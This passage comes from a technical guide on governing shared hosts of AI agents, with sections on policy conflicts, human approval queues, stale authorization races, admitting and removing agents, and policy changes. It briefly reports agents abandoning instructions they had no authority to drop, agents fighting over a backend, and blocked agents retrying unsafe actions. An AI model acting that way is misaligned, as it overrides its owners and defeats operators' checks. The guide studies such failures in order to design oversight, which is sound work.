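| Argumentation | Software works out which arguments defeat which | Records' legal argument defeats Booking's complaint about speed |
| Distributed optimization | Agents compute the joint plan with the lowest total cost | They choose the place, storage period and readers together |
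| Norms | Rules set in advance limit what agents may do | The server's terms require on-site storage of joint files |
| Voting | Agents of equal standing vote | Owners choose among permitted services |
| Learning | Agents learn from experience how to coordinate | Agents learn to spread out their calls |
| Simulation | The host tries joint actions on a digital copy first | The host tests whether the server can store every summary |

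When two demands cannot both be met, Janz and colleagues suggest refusing the request, returning it to its owner or applying a priority rule. When the demands differ but allow a compromise, agents can negotiate, use prices or balance their scores. The storage conflict is of the first kind as long as all three owners insist on their rules, so bargaining can help only after one agrees to be flexible.

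The draft also considers limits that no agent represents. The agents have no one to negotiate with over the server's capacity of 100 calls a minute. The clinic can either put this limit ahead of the agents' goals or make it a formal goal that the arbiter weighs against theirs.

Janz and colleagues call arbitration dependable and transparent but warn that it doesn't scale to many agents with conflicting preferences. Markets work well when many agents compete for a resource, but badly when the agents disagree about what the system should achieve. Learning adapts to unforeseen conflicts but offers only weak guarantees. Janz and colleagues expect real systems to combine several methods.

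An arbiter also needs the right information. Many systems use an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others and sees only their written reports. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested whether facts that matter for compliance get lost in this arrangement. Language models handled 100 versions of a bank's customer checks in three ways: one agent did everything, three agents worked in sequence, or an orchestrator delegated to specialists. The table shows how often a fact that one agent discovered failed to reach the agent that needed it when it had to pass through two handoffs.

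| Model | One agent | Three in sequence | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros result from the design, because it has no other agent to hand facts to. Lost facts caused both missed checks and false alarms. In some cases the report left out a hidden owner of the customer's company, so nobody checked that person. In others it left out differences in date of birth and nationality, which showed that the customer only shared a name with a politically exposed person (someone whose public role calls for extra checks). The orchestrator then raised a false alarm.

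The gap between the two models suggests that better models lose far fewer facts, and neither model tested is near the current frontier. The counts are small, and the agents did the whole job correctly in only 8 of 596 runs. The agents also all worked for one bank. The study is therefore better evidence that reports can lose important facts than of how often they do.

Li and Wang suggest specifying what each report must contain. For policy conflicts, an operator can go further and give the arbiter the policies themselves, because an arbiter, like a hub, needs the shared information itself and not a summary. An orchestrator that receives only "Booking prefers the cloud" can't tell whether Booking's owner forbids on-site storage or merely dislikes it.

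### Asking a person

SARC does not allow language models to settle conflicts at run time. Besanson argues that the operator should either settle a conflict in advance with a precedence rule or send it to a person. If agents negotiate in ordinary language, an auditor cannot check the result against a rule. If a second model acts as the judge, its answers can vary as unpredictably as the behavior it is supposed to control.

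Anthropic's tournament supports this argument, because the losing agents gave up instructions they had no authority to drop. The many truces in which agents asked for human help suggest that agents can still be useful by explaining the conflict and proposing solutions, as long as a rule or a person makes the decision.

Human decisions take time. In one of Besanson's examples, a purchasing agent must wait for approval of any order of €50,000 or more. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system refuses the order. The time limit should depend on how long the action can wait or how long someone could still undo it. In his simulation, SARC sent about 160 of every 1,000 orders to a person. He assumes six minutes per case, which adds up to 16 hours of work.

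Besanson estimates the average wait with a standard formula for queues:

W = P / (c·μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of conflicts arriving per hour, c is the number of people who can decide them, μ is the number each person can decide per hour, and P is the chance that a new conflict has to wait. With one person, P is λ/μ. The wait grows sharply as λ approaches cμ, the number of conflicts that all c people together can decide per hour.

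On a host with many agents, the queue can fill up quickly. Suppose each pair has one conflict every ten hours, and one person can decide ten conflicts an hour:

| Agents | Pairs | Conflicts per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 40 seconds |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 5 minutes |
| 14 | 91 | 9.1 | 1 hour |
| 15 | 105 | 10.5 | Keeps growing |

A second person would cut the wait for fifteen agents to about two minutes, but with twenty agents the wait would be almost an hour again. Real conflicts may be rarer, and many pairs may never interact, but a process that works for ten agents can fail once a few more join. People who get too many requests also tend to approve them without looking closely.

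While a conflict awaits a decision, the host has to block the disputed action and keep the agents from forcing an outcome. The request should go to someone with authority over the rule. The clinic's manager may control the server, but only Booking's owner can waive Booking's rule, unless the owners have agreed otherwise. To decide quickly, that person needs to see the minimal conflict, the reason for each rule and the deadline.

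The best way to reduce the queue is to avoid asking the same question twice. If Booking's owner agrees to on-site storage for one summary, the operator can ask whether the exception should cover all future summaries. If so, the operator can check that a precedence rule for it wouldn't create a cycle with existing rules, then record it. The next summary can then go straight to on-site storage.

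## Keeping the rules in force as agents act, join and leave

A host can combine the policies correctly and settle every conflict, yet still let the agents break a rule if something changes between the decision and the commit. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu give an example. A team is allowed to spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. The host checks both requests before either transfer goes through. Both pass because each check counts only the 9 credits already spent, and the team ends up spending 11.

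Peng and Wu call this stale authorization. A database that only checks whether two programs write to the same record won't detect it, because these agents write to different accounts and share only the total that the policy reads.

Such races are rare, but a single one can do a lot of damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one from October 2025 that involved ordinary automated programs and no language model. Several copies of a program applied plans that tell customers' computers where to find a database service. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. While one copy was running unusually slowly, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check "was stale by this time", and the clean-up deleted the plan now in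 use. Customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours, and engineers had to intervene manually.

### How MasuGate keeps a decision current

MasuGate, Peng and Wu's prototype, sits between the agents and the systems they change. It handles each request in four steps:

1. Find what the decision depends on. The policy reads the team's spending and limit, and the transfer changes the spending. Whoever maintains the database has declared that these all belong under one label, such as "team-budget:research".
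2. Protect it. MasuGate locks that label. Other requests that need the same label wait, while requests with different labels go ahead.
3. Decide. MasuGate evaluates the policy on the current figures while the lock holds.
4. Commit. If the policy allows the transfer, MasuGate moves the credit and updates the total in one transaction, then releases the lock.

The second transfer therefore waits for the first to finish, then fails its check because 10 credits have already been spent. The result is the same as if the agents had taken turns and the host had checked the policy immediately before each action. The agent receives only the outcome, not a permission that it could use later.

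In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. MasuGate committed exactly 50. Cedar, a policy engine that received the spending figure with each request, let through about 81. In a scripted purchasing workflow, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72 purchases per run, about 13 of which were based on outdated decisions. Its built-in cost limiter protected the daily cost limit but not the team budgets or the stock. MasuGate completed about 71 purchases per run, all valid.

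How much enforcing the rules slows agents down depends on how long each action takes. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with a single lock on the whole system, using 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the transfers took almost no time, MasuGate handled 13% fewer per second than the single lock. When each took an extra 10 milliseconds, it handled 64% more, because transfers from different budgets could run at the same time. Hand-written database code was about as fast as MasuGate or slightly faster, but it mixes the policy into the code. Five policy changes required editing 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy in MasuGate.

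Human approval stretches the gap between decision and commit from milliseconds to minutes or hours. Peng and Wu simulated this with approvals that took one second, and measured how much unrelated work finished in the meantime:

| While a person decides, the host | Approvals that became invalid | Unrelated work finished, 8 teams | Unrelated work finished, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
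| Locks nothing and rechecks afterward | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Locks only the affected budget | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Reserves the amount requested | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

Rechecking is safe, but in this test another agent always spent the money first, so every approval was wasted. Reserving the amount works better for anything the host can count, because a competing agent gets a refusal immediately instead of waiting. The low figures for 64 teams are partly due to the prototype's overhead.

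MasuGate's guarantee holds only if the labels cover everything a decision depends on and every change goes through MasuGate. An administrator who directly edits the budget table bypasses it. Outside services are also a problem because they cannot take part in the host's database transaction, for example when the clinic uploads a summary to a cloud service. Peng and Wu suggest reserving what the action needs, sending the request with an identifier that prevents duplicates, and settling the reservation once the result is known. They have not built this.

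### Checking versions or conditions

An agent may think for several minutes before it proposes anything, and locking everything it reads for that long would hold up the others. The host can instead let the agent work without locks and check at the commit whether anything it relied on has changed. Heng shows that this also gives the same result as the agents taking turns, if each proposal records everything it depended on and the host checks and writes in a single step. For a language-model agent, the record must include whatever influenced the proposal, such as a price it read five turns earlier.

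Not every change to a record affects what an agent is about to do, though. Suppose Billing sees that a patient's insurance is active and prepares an invoice for the insurer. Before Billing sends it, Booking might correct the patient's phone number, or the insurance might lapse. A version check blocks the invoice in both cases, because the record has changed. A condition check tests only whether the insurance is still active, so it blocks the invoice if the insurance has lapsed but not if the phone number has changed.

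*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two checks on sixteen operations, such as deleting files and granting access. After harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. Both stopped every dangerous change that the written conditions covered. When tested on five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, the condition check missed all five and the version check missed two. Condition checks therefore suit frequently changed records with well-understood rules, while version checks suit irreversible actions, where an unnecessary block does less harm than a mistake.

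Whether the system checks pairs or the whole group, the check has to happen in the same step as the write. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check. With random timing, the same design failed on at most 0.2% of attempts, so an ordinary load test could easily miss the flaw.

The host should also keep its own record of which version each model read. Some of the models returned the wrong version number, and a wrong number can match the new version by chance. Relying on the models' numbers led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the host kept the record.

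A blocked agent will often try again. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6%. The models in this test were small, so stronger ones may need less explanation.

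### When a committed change doesn't last

A check made when a change is committed cannot show whether the change will still be in place an hour later. Heng tested this with customer-service tasks from a telecom benchmark, in which an assistant controls the phone company's systems and a simulated customer controls the phone. In three tasks, the test software silently undid a change the assistant had made.

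Agents without any checks scored 0.00 on these tasks, and agents whose every action passed an ordinary policy check scored 0.07. Both groups treated the job as finished. In a third setup, the software monitored the committed changes and notified the agent once if a change no longer held. Those agents redid the change in all 15 runs and scored 1.00.

In two other tasks, a figure changed after the agent had read it. Agents with ordinary policy checks acted on the old figure in all 10 runs, yet the benchmark gave them full marks because its grader doesn't test for this mistake. Version checks prevented the mistake every time.

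Heng planted these faults, so the scores don't show how often changes disappear in practice. Any software that keeps checking the result should do equally well. But on a host with several owners, the agent shouldn't redo its change automatically. Another agent may have undone it for a good reason, and two agents that keep restoring their own versions could start fighting, as the agents rewriting one backend did in Anthropic's test. The host should treat the repair as a new proposal and check it against the policies again.

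### Admitting two agents at once

Checks on newcomers can go out of date too. Booking, Billing and Records all permit keeping the patient summary for 60 to 90 days. Suppose two more agents that would help store the summary apply to join the clinic on the same morning. The Lab agent's policy permits 30 to 70 days, and the Insurance agent's permits 80 to 365.

The clinic checks each newcomer against the three residents. Lab has storage periods of 60 to 70 days in common with them, and Insurance has periods of 80 to 90 days, so both pass. But once the clinic has admitted both, the five agents have no storage period in common.

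This is the same race as the two transfers, because both checks used a list of residents that was about to change. The clinic can prevent it by admitting one agent at a time and updating the list after each. If Lab joins first, the shared range shrinks to 60 to 70 days and Insurance fails its check. If Insurance joins first, Lab fails. Admission depends on who applied first, and each owner has to wait for the other's result. The clinic must also test each newcomer against every current resident, and the residents' owners may want to keep their agents private.

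### Testing newcomers against a seed

In the ETH Zurich study *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) look for a test that each developer can run alone. A regulator publishes a "seed", a few reference agents that are compatible with one another. Each developer tests its agent against the seed without seeing other developers' agents. The study identifies which agents the regulator can safely admit based on these tests.

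Its first example uses points in a plane. Any two points must be no more than a fixed distance apart, say 10 centimeters. If the seed is a single point, the points compatible with it form a disk with a radius of 10 centimeters. But two points on opposite sides of the disk can be 20 centimeters apart.

Li and colleagues therefore distinguish seed-compatible agents, which are compatible with the seed, from future-proof agents, which can also join any compatible group that contains the seed. With one seed point, only that point is future-proof, because for any other point there is a seed-compatible point on the far side of the disk that is too far away to be compatible with it.

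Adding seed points makes more points future-proof. The numbers are easiest to follow on a line, again with a maximum distance of 10:

| Seed | Seed-compatible positions | Future-proof positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | Only 0 |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0, 6 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Each new seed point rules out some possible newcomers, so a future-proof point has to be compatible with fewer of them. In the last row, every point compatible with the seed is future-proof, so checking a point against the seed is enough.

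The general result uses maximal compatible groups, which are compatible groups that no further agent can join. Li and colleagues prove that an agent is seed-compatible exactly when it belongs to at least one maximal group that contains the seed, and future-proof exactly when it belongs to all of them. The future-proof condition holds because any compatible group that contains the seed can be made maximal by adding agents. An agent that belongs to every maximal group containing the seed belongs to this one, so it is compatible with the original group. An agent missing from one of these maximal groups cannot join it, so it isn't future-proof.

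So all seed-compatible agents are compatible with one another only if there is just one maximal group. Often there are several, each with its own convention. For example, cars that drive on the left and cars that drive on the right form separate maximal groups. A larger seed rules out some of these groups, which makes it easier for an agent to belong to all the groups that remain.

In the clinic, the three residents can serve as the seed, and each storage period from 60 to 90 days is a possible convention. For each of these 31 periods, all the policies that permit it form a maximal group. A newcomer is seed-compatible if it permits at least one of the periods and future-proof if it permits all 31. Lab and Insurance are seed-compatible but not future-proof.

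The clinic could add a reference agent that permits only 80 to 90 days. Lab would then fail the test against the seed, while Insurance would become future-proof because it permits all 11 remaining periods. With a reference agent that permits only 60 to 70 days, Insurance would fail and Lab would become future-proof. Adding either reference agent to the seed settles the conflict before Lab or Insurance joins, so whoever chooses the seed needs the authority to decide such conflicts.

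A test against the seed also has to give enough detail. Suppose it reports only whether a newcomer shares a storage period with the residents. With the original seed, Insurance and an agent that permits all 31 periods get the same result, so the clinic must admit both or reject both. To be safe, it has to reject both, even though the agent that permits all 31 periods is future-proof. If the test reports which periods the newcomer shares, the clinic can tell the two agents apart.

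Li and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated warehouse, where robots differed in which nearby cells they gave way to. Of 256 designs, 38 worked with copies of themselves, but the largest compatible group had only five designs. When the seed was one member of that group, only that design was future-proof. Adding a second member made either two or all five designs future-proof, depending on the member added. Because the simulation reported only collisions and delays, no safe test could admit any design until the seed left only one possible maximal group.

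Future-proof status can also expire. A car that stops slowly may be future-proof because it can still safely follow the hardest-braking car that anyone makes, but it may lose that status if someone builds a car that brakes harder. The regulator would then have to extend the seed and rerun the tests. No one has yet tried the theory with language-model agents, whose behavior is much harder to sample than a car's braking.

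### When an agent leaves

A departure cannot create a conflict between permission sets, but it can leave something undone or unprotected:

- The departing agent may have had a duty that others relied on. If Billing was the agent that put the on-site copy in place, another agent has to take this over.
- A rule may require a minimum number of participants. A refund that needs three agents cannot go through with two.
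- The agent may leave behind locks, reservations or pending approvals, which the host has to cancel or hand to someone else.
- Its permissions may go on working.

The last problem seems to be common. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, finds many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents from different organizations, includes a test in which the operator revokes a member, then checks that old credentials and cached settings no longer give it access.

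Rules that the owner attached to data should stay in force. If Records leaves the clinic but its patient files remain, the ban on putting those files in the US cloud remains too.

### When a policy changes

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two people's signatures before a change that loosens a policy takes effect. Changes that tighten a policy apply immediately, on the grounds that refusing an action creates no new security risk.

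This is a sensible default, but on a shared host the whole group needs checking whether a policy becomes stricter or looser. A stricter policy can leave the agents with no common option or stop them from meeting an obligation, so the host should intersect the policies again. A looser policy cannot remove options from the intersection, but it may let the agents exceed a shared limit or combine their abilities in a forbidden way.

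Loosening a rule can break a task that used to work. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that must delete file A and then file B. Its policy lists a single-use permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A, and the software uses the first permission that fits. The owner then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B, so the task fails. The agent could also delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

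Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that compares the old and new policies over whole sequences of actions. They tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote, and it approved all 21 that kept every task working and none of the 30 that broke one, usually in about a tenth of a second. Approval means only that the old tasks still work. In another example, raising a limit from one email to two passed the checker but allowed an unwanted second email, so the operator needs a separate safety check.

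An operator without such a checker can replay saved requests. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes running them against both versions of the policy and listing every request that is newly allowed, denied or sent for review. The list is easier to read than a comparison of the two policy texts, but it covers only the requests someone has saved.

Actions the host approved before a change may still be waiting to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. In its example, the system approves a trade under version 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts version 42 even though nobody edited the policy. The program at the end of the queue must reject the trade and have it approved again. A new model, prompt or tool can also require a fresh check, as can a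 change in the market alone.

To undo a bad policy change, the operator should publish the old rules under a new version number. If the host went back to accepting the old number, it could also accept permissions that the operator had since revoked.

### When a new kind of action appears

A new action or rule may depend on a fact that the host doesn't track. Suppose the clinic starts letting agents send summaries to patients' relatives, but only with the patient's consent. The host records the recipient and the file but not consent, so two requests can look identical in its records even though only one of the patients has agreed.

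Heng proposes a procedure for finding such gaps, called certified refinement:

1. Look for two situations that appear the same in the facts the host tracks but allow different actions. If there are none, the facts are sufficient.
2. Otherwise, add the cheapest available fact that distinguishes the two situations, and search again.
3. When the search finds nothing more, try removing facts, starting with the most expensive, and keep each removal that leaves the rest sufficient.

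In the clinic, the procedure would add a consent field. If the clinic keeps consent forms only on paper, no available field distinguishes the two requests, and the procedure reports "unresolved". The host should then refuse to send summaries to relatives until someone enters the forms.

Heng tested this on 200 simulated purchasing projects, each with about twelve facts to choose from and two or three rule changes. The procedure kept the checker's information sufficient at 28% of the cost of sharing every field. The checker accepted no invalid actions and blocked no valid ones that the full set of fields would have allowed. When the checker kept its original facts instead, it accepted 3,961 invalid actions under the old rules and blocked 2,618 valid ones under the new rules.

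The results support treating value changes and rule changes differently. None of the 7,800 value changes required different facts, but all 450 rule changes required rerunning the procedure.

The simulation was small enough to examine every possible situation, and it used no language models. On a real host, someone must first describe the possible situations, and the procedure will miss any fact the description leaves out. The 28% is also a rough measure, because Heng assigned each field a cost from 1 to 4.

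### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should ask for demonstrations as well as documents, because a design can look correct on paper and still have a gap between its check and its commit. For a host like the clinic's, the most useful evidence would be:

- The result of a group check for each kind of joint action, with the policy versions it used. Any "unresolved" result counts as a failure.
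- A forced race. Someone pauses an agent after its check, changes a fact it relied on, and lets it continue. The host should refuse the action.
- An attempt to bypass the host, for example by using an agent's own password to write directly to the database.
- An attempt to act with the credentials of an agent that has left.
- A conflict with no permitted option, to see who receives it and whether that person can answer before the deadline.
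- A recovery drill. During the outage in October 2025, AWS restored the database service, but the system that starts new servers then became overloaded. Engineers had no established procedure for this and needed about three more hours to get it working.

*OpenAgenet* recommends separate verdicts on a newcomer's identity, protocol, authorization, business functions and operations. This is better than one overall grade, because an agent with valid credentials may still have a policy that conflicts with those of the other agents.

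Once the host is running, its operator can use the visible signs in this table to decide which check to run:

| Failure | Visible sign | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more policies conflict | Every pair passes, but the joint task has no permitted option | Intersect all the participants' policies |
| Agents exceed a shared limit | The total is too high, though each agent kept to its own limit | Count the total at the commit, or set quotas |
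| Agents combine harmless abilities | Private data leaves the host, though no agent broke its own rules | Compute everything the combined abilities can lead to |
| Precedence rules form a cycle | The same dispute keeps coming back | Repeatedly remove an agent that yields to no other |
| A decision goes out of date | The log shows a relevant change between approval and action | Check versions or conditions in the same step as the write |
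| Something undoes a committed change | An agent reports success, but the result is gone | Keep checking the result after the commit |
| Two newcomers are incompatible | Both passed admission, but their first joint task fails | Admit one at a time, or require future-proof agents |
| A departed agent keeps its access | The log shows actions under an old credential | Try the credential after revoking it |
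| A looser rule breaks a task | A task that used to work now fails | Compare sequences of actions under both policies |
| A rule depends on an untracked fact | Requests that look identical need different answers | Run certified refinement after each rule change |
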